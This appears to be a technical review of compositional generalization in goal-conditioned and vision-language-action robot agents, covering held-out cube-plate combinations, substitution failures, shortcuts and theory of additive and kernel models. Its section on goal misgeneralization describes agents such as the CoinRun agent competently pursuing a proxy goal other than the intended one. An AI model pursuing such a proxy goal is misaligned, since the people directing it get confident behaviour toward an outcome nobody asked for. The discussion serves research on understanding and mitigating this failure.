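# Compositional generalization to unseen combinations of goal attributes in multi-object agents

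## What a held-out combination of goal attributes is, and the ways an agent can fail on one

A goal-conditioned agent is a program, usually a neural network controlling a robot or a simulated body, that takes a description of the desired outcome as one of its inputs. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learns a single task from a reward signal and isn't told the task when it runs. A goal-conditioned agent must act differently in the same situation depending on its goal. Researchers write its policy, the function that turns inputs into actions, as π(a | s, g), which is the probability of action a given the observation s and the goal g.

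The goal g is usually a state vector (a list of numbers, such as the coordinates where a cube should end up), an image of the finished scene, or a sentence. Images are much easier to obtain than sentences because, as *Goal Representations for Instruction Following* explains, any recorded attempt demonstrates how to reach the state it ended in, whereas somebody has to write the sentence. The policy in *Multimodal Diffusion Transformer* (2024) learns from both, with one captioned demonstration per task and 49 uncaptioned ones whose final state serves as the goal image.

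The forms also differ in what they leave unspecified. "Put the blue cube on the green plate" specifies one cube and one plate, and the other objects on the table can be anywhere. A photograph of the result also fixes where the yellow cube lies, even if its position doesn't matter to the task.

### Sixteen goals on a grid

In one task, a table holds four cubes and four plates, one of each in red, green, blue and yellow. Each goal has two attributes, the cube and the plate, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) built this task in simulation and on a real robot arm to test vision-language-action models (VLAs). VLAs are robot policies that start from a pretrained vision-language model and map camera images and an instruction to movements.

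In their notation a goal is a tuple (e₁, …, e_K) with one entry per attribute, and C is the set of tuples in the training demonstrations. A held-out combination is a tuple outside C whose every entry occurs somewhere inside C. Coverage means which combinations C contains. Here are three possible coverages of the grid, with x for a trained combination and a dot for an absent one:

```
               all but one     row + column    diagonal
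plate:         R  G  B  Y      R  G  B  Y      R  G  B  Y
red cube       x  x  x  x      x  x  x  x      x  .  .  .
green cube     x  x  x  x      x  .  .  .      .  x  .  .
blue cube      x  .  x  x      x  .  .  .      .  .  x  .
yellow cube    x  x  x  x      x  .  .  .      .  .  .  x
```

None of the three training sets includes "blue cube on green plate", but they prepare the agent for it very differently. When all but one cell is trained, the agent has put the blue cube on the three other plates and the three other cubes on the green plate. When one row and one column are trained (seven cells, with nine held out), the plate word matters only if the cube is red, because every other cube always went to the red plate. When only the diagonal is trained (four cells, with twelve held out), the two colours always match, so a policy that reads just one of the colour words can complete every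 training task. Yang and colleagues trained on the diagonal, with 50 simulated demonstrations per combination, and tested on the other twelve combinations.

The request is fair only if, as they explicitly assume, changing the object named for a later step does not change the action required now, given the same observation and current step. For example, the robot reaches for the blue cube in the same way whichever plate comes next. The assumption fails if the robot must hold a mug by the handle to hang it and by the rim to stack it. Seeing "pick up the mug" in one task then does not teach the grasp needed for the other, so a failure there is weaker evidence about the agent's ability to recombine what it has learned.

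Existing datasets don't fit the grid as neatly. Yang and colleagues extracted three objects and five destinations from LIBERO-Goal, one suite of the robot-manipulation benchmark LIBERO. Six of the fifteen object-destination pairs had demonstrations. Before running any model, the researchers chose five of the other nine for testing, leaving out pairs whose physical difficulty could have confounded the result.

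### Three problems under one name

"Compositional generalization" covers more than held-out combinations. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (Lin, Bouneffouf and Rish, 2023) includes both new compositions of goals and changes in the number of entities. On the cube table, "blue cube on green plate" is a new combination of known attributes. A purple cube has a new attribute value if no training goal was purple, and a table with six cubes has more objects than the four used in training.

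Philosophers of language have older names for part of this division, which Lin and colleagues review. Systematicity means that anyone who understands two sentences can also understand the sentences that recombine their parts. Productivity is the capacity to understand an unlimited number of new expressions. Held-out combinations test something like systematicity, as does the best-known language example, the 2018 SCAN dataset. Recurrent networks that had learned "run", "run twice" and "jump" from SCAN failed on "jump twice". Changing the number of cubes tests something closer to productivity.

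Some experiments mix these problems. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach objects drawn from three colours and four shapes. They then tested the agents on pairs from a pool of 24 objects, which included a fourth colour and two more shapes that had never served as training goals. This suits their question of what such agents come to prefer. But an agent may fail on a purple cube because its vision does not separate purple from blue, or on six cubes because its network has input slots for only four, and neither failure shows whether it can combine "blue cube" and "green plate".

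### What can happen when someone asks for an untrained pair

A diagonally trained agent asked to put the blue cube on the green plate may do so. It may instead complete a trained combination that shares one attribute with the request, either the blue cube on the blue plate or the green cube on the green plate. It may also complete one that shares neither attribute, such as the red cube on the red plate. Or it may do nothing recognisable and drift, freeze or drop the cube. A substitution is when the agent competently completes a familiar combination in place of the requested one. An incoherent failure is when it completes no recognisable combination. Yang and colleagues photographed a substitution on the real robot with this instruction, in which the policy, after standard fine-tuning, picked up the blue cube and set it on the blue plate.

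The agent can also fail by placing the blue cube on the yellow plate. This placement is competent but wrong, and the agent was never trained to make it, so it should be counted separately in a careful tally.

One policy can fail in both ways. *DeRail* (2026) includes recordings of a robot policy, LingBot-VA, under two kinds of interference. The policy cleanly grasped an object belonging to a different task after an intervention on the instruction, while the gripper drifted to the right and slightly downward after an intervention on the visual input. Neither case tests held-out combinations, but the same distinction between grasping the wrong object and moving incorrectly matters for them.

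Yang and colleagues sorted outcomes automatically by running the success checks of all ten original LIBERO-Goal tasks on every rollout (one recorded attempt) and assigning it to whichever check passed first. This method takes little effort and is repeatable, but the "none" bin, for rollouts that passed no check, mixes different outcomes, including attempts that failed before the robot had grasped the right object. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, had people watch the videos and choose among seven labels, including one for hybrids that combine pieces of several movements. Two annotators gave the same label to 73.5% of 117 rollouts, and they agreed on 90.6% when judging only whether the robot had followed a familiar behaviour. The coarse distinction is therefore fairly reliable, but finer breakdowns are less certain.

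A success rate alone does not distinguish these failures. Two policies can both score 0 out of 12 on the held-out cells, one because it cannot lift a cube from an unfamiliar position, the other because it always matches by colour, though it handles the objects without error. More practice at lifting might help the first policy but would not help the second.

Chance level also matters when interpreting success rates on held-out combinations. A policy that completes one of the sixteen combinations at random succeeds about 6% of the time. One that always takes the right cube and then picks a plate at random succeeds 25% of the time, which can look like partial composition even though the policy ignores the plate word. A policy that only ever completes trained combinations scores 0% on the held-out ones, which is worse than random guessing, even though it may well move more smoothly than the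 other two.

Chance success rates can also be high. *LangForce* (2026) compares a standard VLA on LIBERO with a version given images but no instruction. In the three suites where each scene belongs to a single task, the version without instructions succeeded on 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0% of attempts, compared with 97.8%, 98.8% and 92.0% for the full model. A high score in these suites is therefore almost no evidence that a policy uses its instruction. In LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share a scene, the version without instructions succeeded on 9.8% of attempts, about the rate expected from guessing among ten tasks, while the full model succeeded on 97.4%.

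An agent can also fail because the test is faulty. Chen and colleagues report that the released evaluation code for LIBERO-PRO, a set of altered LIBERO tasks, gave the policy the original instruction but scored it on the altered goal, so a policy that followed its instruction correctly would have been scored as failing. They corrected this. To check that the altered tasks in one suite were doable, they also ran a scripted controller with access to the true object positions, and it completed 90 of 100.

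### Two shortcuts that end on the same plate

A policy that takes a scene shortcut infers the task from the scene's appearance and neglects the instruction. Yang and colleagues call this a vision shortcut. A policy that takes an instruction shortcut responds to the instruction with a location or movement from training, regardless of what the current scene requires. Chen and colleagues write an idealised version of the instruction shortcut as π(a | k(ℓ)), where ℓ is the instruction and k(ℓ) is the trained instruction nearest to it. They contrast this with a grounded policy, which first finds what the instruction refers to in the current scene and then acts on it.

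Given the instruction "blue cube on green plate", an agent using either shortcut can put the blue cube on the blue plate. If it follows the nearest trained sentence, only half of that sentence matches the instruction, because the full combination was held out. If it follows the camera image, the image resembles the middle of every blue-on-blue demonstration once the gripper holds the blue cube. The outcome class therefore does not identify the shortcut. Measuring earlier in the movement can help, and *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) uses the gripper's first closing. Another approach is to rearrange the scene while keeping the instruction fixed, or to change the instruction while keeping the scene fixed. A training example made in this way, so that a different action may be required, is a counterfactual pair.

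### Wrong goal or missing skill

AI safety researchers have terms for nearly the same split. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) use "goal misgeneralization" for an agent that keeps its capabilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal, and "capability failure" for one that stops doing anything sensible. Their main example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end. As a baseline for accidental success, they also computed how often an agent would bump into an invisible coin.

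Their formal definition compares two explanations of a trajectory τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)  and  p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here R ranges over reward functions an agent might be pursuing, d ranges over policies with no objective, and η gives the prior weight of each. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward is low and, on average over its trajectories, p_agt exceeds p_dev. The second condition means that the behaviour looks more like the pursuit of some goal than like a policy with no objective.

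Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add a condition that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would be enough for it to do the task. In their example, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully despite repeated penalties, which is goal misgeneralization.

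Substitution looks a lot like the second case. The robot grasps, carries and places without trouble, but its behaviour fits a goal that nobody requested. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a proxy goal as one that induces similar behaviour to the true goal in most training situations and very different behaviour in some new ones. A situation distinguishes the two if an agent that pursues the proxy optimally can fall short on the true goal. For a robot trained on the diagonal, "put the cube on the plate of its own colour" is such a proxy. All twelve held-out combinations distinguish it from following the instruction, and none of the four trained ones do.

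The analogy is imperfect for two reasons. The CoinRun agent's only information about its goal was its training reward, which was correct, whereas the cube robot is given the correct goal in words at test time and still fails. It is also uncertain whether the robot meets Shah and colleagues' capability condition. The robot has picked up blue cubes and placed things on green plates, which makes it plausible, but does not prove, that it could do both in sequence.

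The distinction matters when repairing an agent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of the world and a model of reward. If the reward model is biased, a better world model makes the agent more competent at pursuing the wrong thing. Likewise, if a robot's grasping improved, it would successfully place some objects it used to fumble, but on the wrong plate.

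The attribute an agent follows when it has to choose also varies between studies. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more. Their agents' choices were still far from erratic, since a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs set aside for checking. Neither study gave its agents a goal input.

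Whether a substituting policy "has" the wrong goal or merely misreads its input remains open. Perhaps it represents "green plate" correctly but matches colours anyway out of learned habit. Or perhaps the part of the network that processes the sentence turns it into something close to "blue cube on blue plate", and the rest carries that out. The agent's behaviour on video would look the same in both cases. Shah and colleagues avoid the question by requiring only behaviour consistent with a goal, not an internal representation of one.

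In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger studied agents that could receive some goals explicitly and others not, and that generally pursued a mixture. They propose that subtle features of the environment act as a second, unofficial goal input. If that is right, the effective goal depends on both g and s, and pursuing the wrong goal is not sharply distinct from misreading the input. A similar overlap arises in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where agents propose targets and then judge whether they can reach them. A mistaken judgement is an error about capability, but it also changes which target the agent pursues. For robots, behavioural tests alone probably cannot distinguish these failures; that requires measurements and changes inside the network.

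### Factored, object-centric and disentangled goals

Many proposed remedies start with how the agent represents the goal. A goal encoder is a learned network that turns a goal image, state or sentence into a vector z, which the policy takes as input instead of the raw goal.

A factored goal has a separate part for each object or attribute, such as z = (z_cube, z_plate). The hope is that, for a held-out combination, the policy has already been trained on both parts and only the pairing is new.

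In a disentangled representation, separate coordinates encode separate attributes. Lin and colleagues describe it as a small set of factors that jointly generate the observations, and the encoder typically has to discover these factors from data. If it succeeds, switching the plate from blue to green changes only one coordinate, so whatever the policy learned about cubes should still apply.

An object-centric (or entity-centric) representation encodes an image as a set of vectors, ideally one per object. The policy can then apply the same computation to each vector, so what it learns about one cube applies to others, and the number of objects can grow. Early results were mixed. Lin and colleagues' survey describes one framework with set-based and attention-based networks that handled new numbers of objects and new compositions, and another study in which existing attention and graph networks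 performed poorly when the number of cubes changed.

A representation can separate attributes without recording which object has which, and the reverse is also possible. A code with one coordinate for "blue is involved" and another for "green is involved" separates the colours perfectly, but it represents a blue cube on a green plate the same way as a green cube on a blue plate. A code with a vector for each object would record which object has which colour, even if colour and shape were thoroughly mixed inside each vector.

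None of them forces the policy to use the goal representation it receives. Even with a flawless z = (z_cube, z_plate), a diagonally trained agent can ignore z_plate, take the cube to the plate of the same colour, and make no errors on the training set.

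## Theory of what the training combinations determine

A network can fail on a held-out combination because it learned badly, or because its training data never settled what the right answer was. The simplest setting for telling these apart is one where the attributes combine by addition. Let f(i, j) be a number the agent must produce for cube i and plate j, such as its score for one particular action. Suppose that

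f(i, j) = a(i) + b(j)

with one unknown number for each cube and one for each plate, and that training reveals f on the trained cells of the 4 × 4 grid and nowhere else.

### Filling in a grid of sums

Number the colours red 1, green 2, blue 3 and yellow 4, and suppose training gives three scores: f(1,1) = 2, f(3,1) = 5 and f(1,4) = 3. The first two lie in the same column, so subtracting one from the other cancels b(1) and leaves a(3) − a(1) = 3. Going from the red cube to the blue cube therefore adds 3, whatever the plate. On the yellow plate the red cube scores 3, so the blue cube must score 6:

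f(3,4) = f(3,1) − f(1,1) + f(1,4) = 5 − 2 + 3 = 6

The agent never practised "blue cube on yellow plate", but only one score for it is consistent with the training combinations. The individual values of a and b remain unknown, because adding 10 to every a and subtracting 10 from every b leaves every sum unchanged, but the agent needs only the sums.

In general, the trained cells determine all the others if and only if the following graph is connected. It has a dot for each row and each column, and a line between a row and a column when their cell is in the training set. The example contains the path row 3, column 1, row 1, column 4. When a path joins a row to a column, alternately adding and subtracting the scores along it gives the score of their cell. When no path joins them, we can add a number c to every a in the connected piece that contains the row and subtract c from every b in that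 piece. This leaves every trained sum the same, because both ends of each line lie in the same piece, but it changes the held-out sum by c, so the trained cells don't determine that sum.

Connecting eight dots takes at least seven lines, which is the number in one row plus one column. The diagonal has only four lines, so it leaves four separate pieces, each containing a cube and the plate of the same colour, and determines none of the twelve held-out scores. If all four diagonal scores are 2, for instance, they fit both a = (2, 2, 2, 2) with b = (0, 0, 0, 0) and a = (2, 12, 22, 32) with b = (0, −10, −20, −30). The first gives the blue cube on the green plate a score of 2, and the second gives it 12. Adding red on green, green on blue and blue on yellow to the diagonal would connect the four pieces and determine all the remaining scores.

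Seven cells are necessary but may not be enough. A training set with all nine combinations of red, green and blue, plus yellow on yellow, has ten cells and includes every colour in both roles. But the yellow cube and yellow plate form a separate piece, so all six held-out scores remain undetermined. The LIBERO-Goal test of Yang and colleagues has a similar gap. Its three objects and five destinations make eight dots, and the six demonstrated pairs leave them in at least two pieces. An additive rule alone can't determine all nine other pairs, so a model that got them all right would have to draw on something else, perhaps what it learned about words before it was trained to control a robot.

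The free constants on the diagonal correspond to real differences in behaviour. Let f be the score for carrying the cube to the green plate. A policy that follows the plate word has b(green) = 1 and zeros elsewhere, while one that matches colours has a(green) = 1 and zeros elsewhere. They differ only by a constant on the green piece, so the four trained scores can't distinguish the two policies.

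### Published theorems and their assumptions

The closest published version of this argument is in *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024). It represents each combination as a string of zeros and ones, with a single 1 marking the value of each attribute. Its "discrete affine hull" contains every combination whose string is a weighted sum of trained strings, where the weights add up to 1 and may be negative. With two attributes, being in this hull is the same condition as having a path in the graph. In the paper's example of bird photographs, the trained groups are landbirds on land, landbirds on water and waterbirds on water. Weights of +1, −1 and +1 produce the missing group, waterbirds on land, just as 5 − 2 + 3 produced the missing score above.

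They extend a model of images in this way, where the probability of image x given attributes z is proportional to exp(−Σ Eᵢ(x, zᵢ)), with one "energy" term per attribute. If the true and learned distributions both have this form and agree on every trained combination, they agree on the whole hull. They also prove that no such guarantee extends beyond it. The result assumes that attributes produce images in the same way at test time as in training. It concerns recognising attributes in an image, so it is relevant to how an agent reads a goal image but does not address how the agent should act on it.

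Earlier theorems rely on different assumptions. Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, study models f(x) = Σ fᵢ(xᵢ), where each fᵢ can be any function of its own feature. They prove that such models extrapolate if each feature on its own is distributed much as in training and the covariance of the features is well-conditioned, which roughly means that no feature is nearly predictable from the others. Diagonal training violates the covariance condition as badly as possible, because the cube's colour predicts the plate's exactly. Dong and Ma call their assumptions stylized.

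*Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) allows components to combine in ways other than addition. An output has the form C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)), where each φ processes one component and C joins the results. The theorem requires smooth functions, a model that uses the true C, training data in which every component value occurs, and one starting point where the learned φ's are already correct. The data must also be varied enough to reveal each component in full. For example, if one shape always hides part of another, more data of the same kind won't show the hidden part.

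They tested this by training networks to draw two small shapes from a description of each. In one training set, one shape always stayed in a base configuration while the other varied, which is the continuous version of one row plus one column. An ordinary network scored an R² of 0.948 on the kind of scene it had trained on but −0.500 over all combinations, which is worse than always drawing the average picture. A network built with the correct C and trained on the same data scored 0.957 and 0.951, respectively.

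Training on a band around the diagonal was also enough for the network with the correct C (R² of 0.945 over all combinations). This is consistent with the cube example, because a continuous band pairs each value of one component with a range of neighbouring values of the other, which links all the combinations in the band, whereas the four diagonal cells have no values in common. For a robot, the demanding assumption is that C is known, since nobody can give the network the correct rule for turning a cube and a plate into a movement.

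The networks in those experiments receive the component descriptions as input. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) studies when a model can also discover the components from images. Its decoder produces an image as a sum of images, one for each block of hidden variables. If the decoder reconstructs the training images exactly and is nonlinear enough, each learned block corresponds to one true block, and the decoder can produce combinations absent from training, such as two balls that are both high when at least one was always low in training. The theorem requires factors that vary continuously, so it could apply to a cube's position but not to a choice among four colours. It also doesn't cover the decoders that object-centric models normally use, where masks divide each pixel among the objects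 and the image is no longer a plain sum.

In some tasks, two attributes interact, so their combined effect is not the sum of their separate effects. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) handles these interactions with a hierarchy of hidden variables, each computed from a few "parents". A model can handle a new combination if, for every variable, the required values of its parents occurred together in some training example. For example, it can depict a peacock eating rice if it has learned the eating-rice part from a chicken. The fewer parents each variable has, the fewer combinations the training data must cover. A mug is gripped differently for hanging than for stacking, so the grip has two parents, the object and the purpose, and the required pair must appear in training.

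Two further results concern the learner. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) analyses a learner that generalizes only by swapping fragments that behaved alike in training. It can reach exactly the inputs that a chain of swaps connects to the training data, so connectivity matters again, but in a graph whose nodes are whole inputs. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that generalization is guaranteed only if the network's computation matches the task's structure and its internal representations are unambiguous. Including every component in the training data is not enough by itself.

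### One added fact

Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, runs experiments to distinguish too little training from missing information. The networks store each entity as a point and each relation as a displacement, so "a stands in relation r to b" means x_a + r ≈ x_b. In every simulated world, one step of relation z equals a step of x followed by a step of y. Rydel derives that the training facts force the learned displacements to obey this law exactly when no direction of change breaks the law while leaving all training errors at zero. Sliding one piece of the cube grid by c is one such direction.

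In one experiment, the networks saw facts about all three relations, but the z-facts connected different entities from those on the x-then-y paths, so the data did not determine the law. Rydel then added a single z-fact that joined the two ends of a known path. After 2,000 more passes through the data, networks with one, two and three layers correctly answered 77.4%, 100% and 100% of the held-out z-questions. Copies trained for just as long without the extra fact correctly answered 10.9%, 3.2% and 2.6%, and their accuracy changed by less than one percentage point during this additional training.

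Even when the training data determine an answer, a network can take a long time to learn it. In another of Rydel's experiments, the data determined all 16 laws from the start, but the typical time for one-layer networks to master a law ranged from 4,000 to over 21,000 passes. An agent that fails on a held-out combination early in training may therefore succeed later, provided the data determine the answer.

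### Why a two-attribute model can only add

The theorems with positive results mostly assume an additive or otherwise structured model. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, start from flexible models and derive additivity as a consequence. They study kernel models, which pass the input through fixed features φ(x) and learn only a weighted sum of those features. One can write the output of such a model as

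f(x) = Σₙ αₙ K(x, xₙ)

where the xₙ are the training examples, the αₙ are learned numbers, and K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′) measures the similarity of two inputs. Very wide neural networks behave approximately like this when training barely changes their internal features.

Lippl and Stachenfeld call a representation compositionally structured if the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. The simplest example for the cube task is a perfectly disentangled goal, written as eight digits, four for the cube and four for the plate, with a single 1 in each half. The similarity is then κ₂ for identical combinations, κ₁ for those that share a cube or a plate, and κ₀ for those that share neither. They prove that passing such an input through an infinitely wide network with random weights preserves this structure.

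Now take a held-out combination (i, j). Some training examples share its cube, some share its plate, and the rest share neither. None shares both, because (i, j) was held out. Sorting the sum by these cases gives

f(i, j) = κ₀A + (κ₁ − κ₀)(Rᵢ + Cⱼ)

where A is the sum of all the α's, Rᵢ the sum over trained cells in row i, and Cⱼ the sum over trained cells in column j. The result is a constant plus a number for the cube plus a number for the plate. On trained cells the model has an extra term for the exact pair, which lets it fit any training scores at all. On held-out cells that term vanishes and the model can only add.

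Their Theorem 4.2 extends this to any number of attributes. The output is a sum of terms f_J(z_J), one for each set J of the new input's components that appeared together in some training example. They call this conjunction-wise additivity. If the goal also specified which of two arms to use, the sum could include a term for "blue cube, left arm" when that pair had appeared in training, even though the full triple was new.

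This rules out some tasks no matter how many combinations the training set covers. Every additive rule satisfies f(1,1) + f(2,2) = f(1,2) + f(2,1). A rule that outputs 1 when two colours match and 0 when they differ can't be additive, because the left side would be 2 and the right side 0. Lippl and Stachenfeld give the example of equivalence, where the model learns that A matches B and that B matches C, and should infer that A matches C. On this task, kernel models with compositionally structured inputs can memorise the training pairs but can't generalize systematically to the others. Following the plate word is additive, so this limit doesn't rule out the cube task.

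After diagonal training, the formula gives the blue plate and the green plate exactly the same score for "blue cube on green plate", so the four demonstrated combinations don't favour either plate. The scores are equal because the trained blue-on-blue example shares the cube with the instruction and the green-on-green example shares the plate, so both have similarity κ₁. Anything that gives one word more weight than the other breaks the tie. The robot substitutes the blue plate if the cube word weighs more, and follows the instruction if the plate word does.

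### The memorization leak

When the trained cells connect the whole grid, a purely additive model has only one solution. But a kernel model also has the extra term for each trained pair, and that term can fit part of the output that the attribute terms should account for. Lippl and Stachenfeld call the resulting error a memorization leak.

Its size depends on a quantity called salience. For two components, salience is S = (κ₁ − κ₀)/(κ₂ − κ₀), the share of the representation that belongs to one component alone. The two components together take up 2S, and the remaining 1 − 2S belongs to the specific pair. The list of eight digits has S = 0.5, so nothing is left for pairs. Passing the list through a nonlinear network lowers S.

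The test task is addition. Each of two symbols stands for a hidden number from −4 to 4, and the model must output the sum. The possible pairs form a 9 × 9 grid, and the training set contains the full row and column for each of p values. If p = 1 and the value is 0, the model trains on the 17 pairs that contain a 0 and must predict the sums of the other 64.

Consider how the model learns the contribution of one symbol with value v outside the trained rows. The symbol appears in p training pairs on each side. Gradient descent starting from zero spreads the credit in proportion to how strongly each feature responds and how many examples use it. The feature for the symbol has strength S and receives a push from p examples, so it takes a share pS. The feature for each particular pair has strength 1 − 2S and receives a push from one example. (The partner's values cancel out, because Lippl and Stachenfeld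 assume that both the full set of values and the trained set average zero.) The symbol therefore ends up with only a fraction of its true value:

m = pS / (pS + 1 − 2S) = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

On a held-out pair the model outputs m(v₁ + v₂) instead of v₁ + v₂. Some values of m are:

| Salience S | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

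With S = 0.4 and p = 1, the model outputs about 4.7 for 3 + 4, although it makes no errors on the training pairs. More rows and columns help because they give the shared feature more examples while each pair still has only one. The formula is the same whether the held-out values lie between the trained ones or outside them.

How much this would hurt an agent depends on how it uses the number. Multiplying every score by the same m leaves the highest score highest, so an agent that picks the best-scoring plate would still choose the same one, but an agent that outputs a coordinate would stop short of the plate.

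Lippl and Stachenfeld looked for the same error in trained image networks, using pairs of handwritten digits for convolutional networks and pairs of photographs for residual networks and vision transformers. The answers on held-out pairs were compressed and roughly proportional to the true sums, though noisier for the residual networks and transformers. Larger training sets reduced the compression, as did moving the two digits further apart, which made the convolutional networks represent the pair less as a unit. The formula's exact values did not hold for the trained networks because S changed substantially during training. Some fully connected networks also avoided the error entirely when trained on the two extreme values, −4 and 4. The formula therefore predicts which changes help better than it predicts the size of the error in a real network.

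### The shortcut bias

A second failure occurs when one component happens to predict the answer in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld study it with a task that has three components (a context and two features). The first feature determines the answer in context 1, and the second determines it in context 2. Each feature has six values, three for each of the two categories. The rule is conjunction-wise additive because the model can learn one number for each pairing of context and feature value, with zero for the irrelevant feature, and add these numbers to get the answer.

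The hardest split leaves out every input whose first feature indicates category 2 and whose second indicates category 1. For each context, 27 of the 36 feature pairs remain:

| First feature | Second feature | Feature pairs | Answer in context 1 | Answer in context 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| category 1 | category 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| category 1 | category 2 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| category 2 | category 2 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
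| category 2 | category 1 | held out | 2 | 1 |

A model that always answers 1 in context 1 and 2 in context 2 gets two thirds of the training cases right in each context (18 of 27) without using the features. It can memorise the rest from their exact triples. This shortcut is wrong on every held-out input. In an easier split that leaves out only four of the nine feature pairs, the shortcut correctly predicts 18 of 32 cases in each context, or 9/16, which is just over half.

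The kernel models scored either 100% or 0% on a given version of the task. They succeeded on the hardest split only if their representation gave enough weight to pairs of components relative to single ones. This relative weight depended on details such as the network's depth and nonlinearity. A much wider range of representations worked on the easier splits. Convolutional, residual and transformer networks followed the same pattern, scoring above chance on the easier splits and below chance on the hardest.

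Scores below chance on these two-way questions suggest that the model consistently applies a wrong rule, as a robot's substitutions do. For a robot, the scene could serve as the context. In the LIBERO suites with one task per scene, the scene predicts the correct behaviour in every demonstration, rather than in two thirds of cases, so training encourages reliance on it much more strongly.

### What disentangled goals leave unsolved

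Even when a task is additive and the goal representation is perfectly disentangled, generalization can still fail in three ways. The trained combinations may form disconnected groups, the policy may attribute the effects of single attributes to pairs, and a misleading correlation may be easier to learn than the rule. A better goal encoder doesn't address the first problem. It may help with the other two, but later layers can undo the benefit. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that in a random network with the common ReLU nonlinearity, the weight on the full combination approaches 1 as the number of layers grows, so a very deep network of this kind is in effect a lookup table even when its input is disentangled.

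Lippl and Stachenfeld also examined 1,800 disentangled encoders trained on dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes that vary in position, size and rotation. Similarities in these encoders departed substantially from the ideal pattern that the theory assumes. Averaged over many versions of each task, simple readouts from the encoders were still largely additive, and most fell below chance when the split left out a whole block of feature combinations. But the measured salience no longer predicted the size of the error on addition, though the formula for m implies that it should.

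Additivity does not limit every network, because ordinary training can change a network's features, whereas kernel models keep theirs fixed. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained small networks from very small initial weights, which encourages such change, and the networks solved the equivalence task that kernel models can't. The networks used the same internal unit for overlapping pairs, such as A with B and B with C, so the unit also responded to A with C. Convolutional networks managed this partly when the two digits stood apart, and not at all when the digits overlapped.

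### How much coverage trained networks need

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh measured how accuracy on held-out combinations depends on coverage when the network learns its own features (*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, 2025). They trained image classifiers to predict two attributes, such as a digit and its colour. Each attribute had n values, each of which appeared in k training combinations.

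With n = 3 and k = 1, the training set is a diagonal of three combinations. Even with four times as many images, accuracy on the held-out combinations remained 60 to 80 percentage points below accuracy on the trained ones. This is unsurprising, because more images of the same three combinations add no lines to the graph.

They also prove that k = 2 is enough if the features are already a sum of one vector per attribute value and those vectors are sufficiently independent. The proof uses a cyclic pattern, in which each value occurs with its own partner and the next one along, and the arrangement matters. On the cube grid, one could train red and green cubes on red and green plates, and blue and yellow cubes on blue and yellow plates. Every colour then has two partners, but the graph is in two pieces and the other eight combinations remain open. (The proof also calls the 2n equations of the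 cycle independent. They aren't quite, because adding and subtracting them in turn around the loop gives zero, but the sums for held-out pairs come out the same.)

Networks trained from scratch needed far more combinations than this minimum. On ten digits in ten colours, 19 well-placed combinations would determine an additive rule. A standard residual network trained on 40 of the 100 combinations reached 66.0% accuracy on unseen combinations, and one trained on 80 reached 95.1%, with 60,000 images in both cases. The 66% overstates how well the first network generalized, because it is an average over the two attributes, and a network that always named one correctly and guessed the other would score 55%. Uselis and colleagues also deliberately favoured the networks by selecting the version of each with the highest test accuracy.

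They describe three stages. When training covers less than about 10% of combinations, the features barely separate the attributes. In the middle range, a classifier trained on all combinations can recover both attributes from the features, but the network's own predictions on held-out combinations are still unreliable. The features come close to a sum of separate parts only above about 75%, and accuracy on held-out combinations then exceeds 90% on most of the datasets. Under the theorem, a few combinations are sufficient if the features are additive, but these networks acquired additive features only after seeing most of the combinations.

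Pretraining somewhat improves generalization to unseen combinations. Uselis and colleagues froze several pretrained image encoders and trained small classifiers on top. With one version of the DINO encoder, accuracy on held-out pairs of shape and colour rose from 70% when training covered a quarter of the combinations to 95% when it covered 93% of them. With CLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions, it rose from 64% to 84%. Both did better than a network trained from scratch, but their accuracy still depended on coverage.

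None of these experiments involves an agent acting over time, and Lippl and Stachenfeld list very large models as untested. A classifier makes a single prediction, which doesn't affect its input, whereas a robot's movements change what its camera sees. A policy could therefore begin correctly on a held-out combination but switch to a familiar one halfway through, when it starts relying on a scene shortcut, and a theory of single predictions can't represent that error.

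## Controlled experiments with agents trained from scratch to follow attribute instructions

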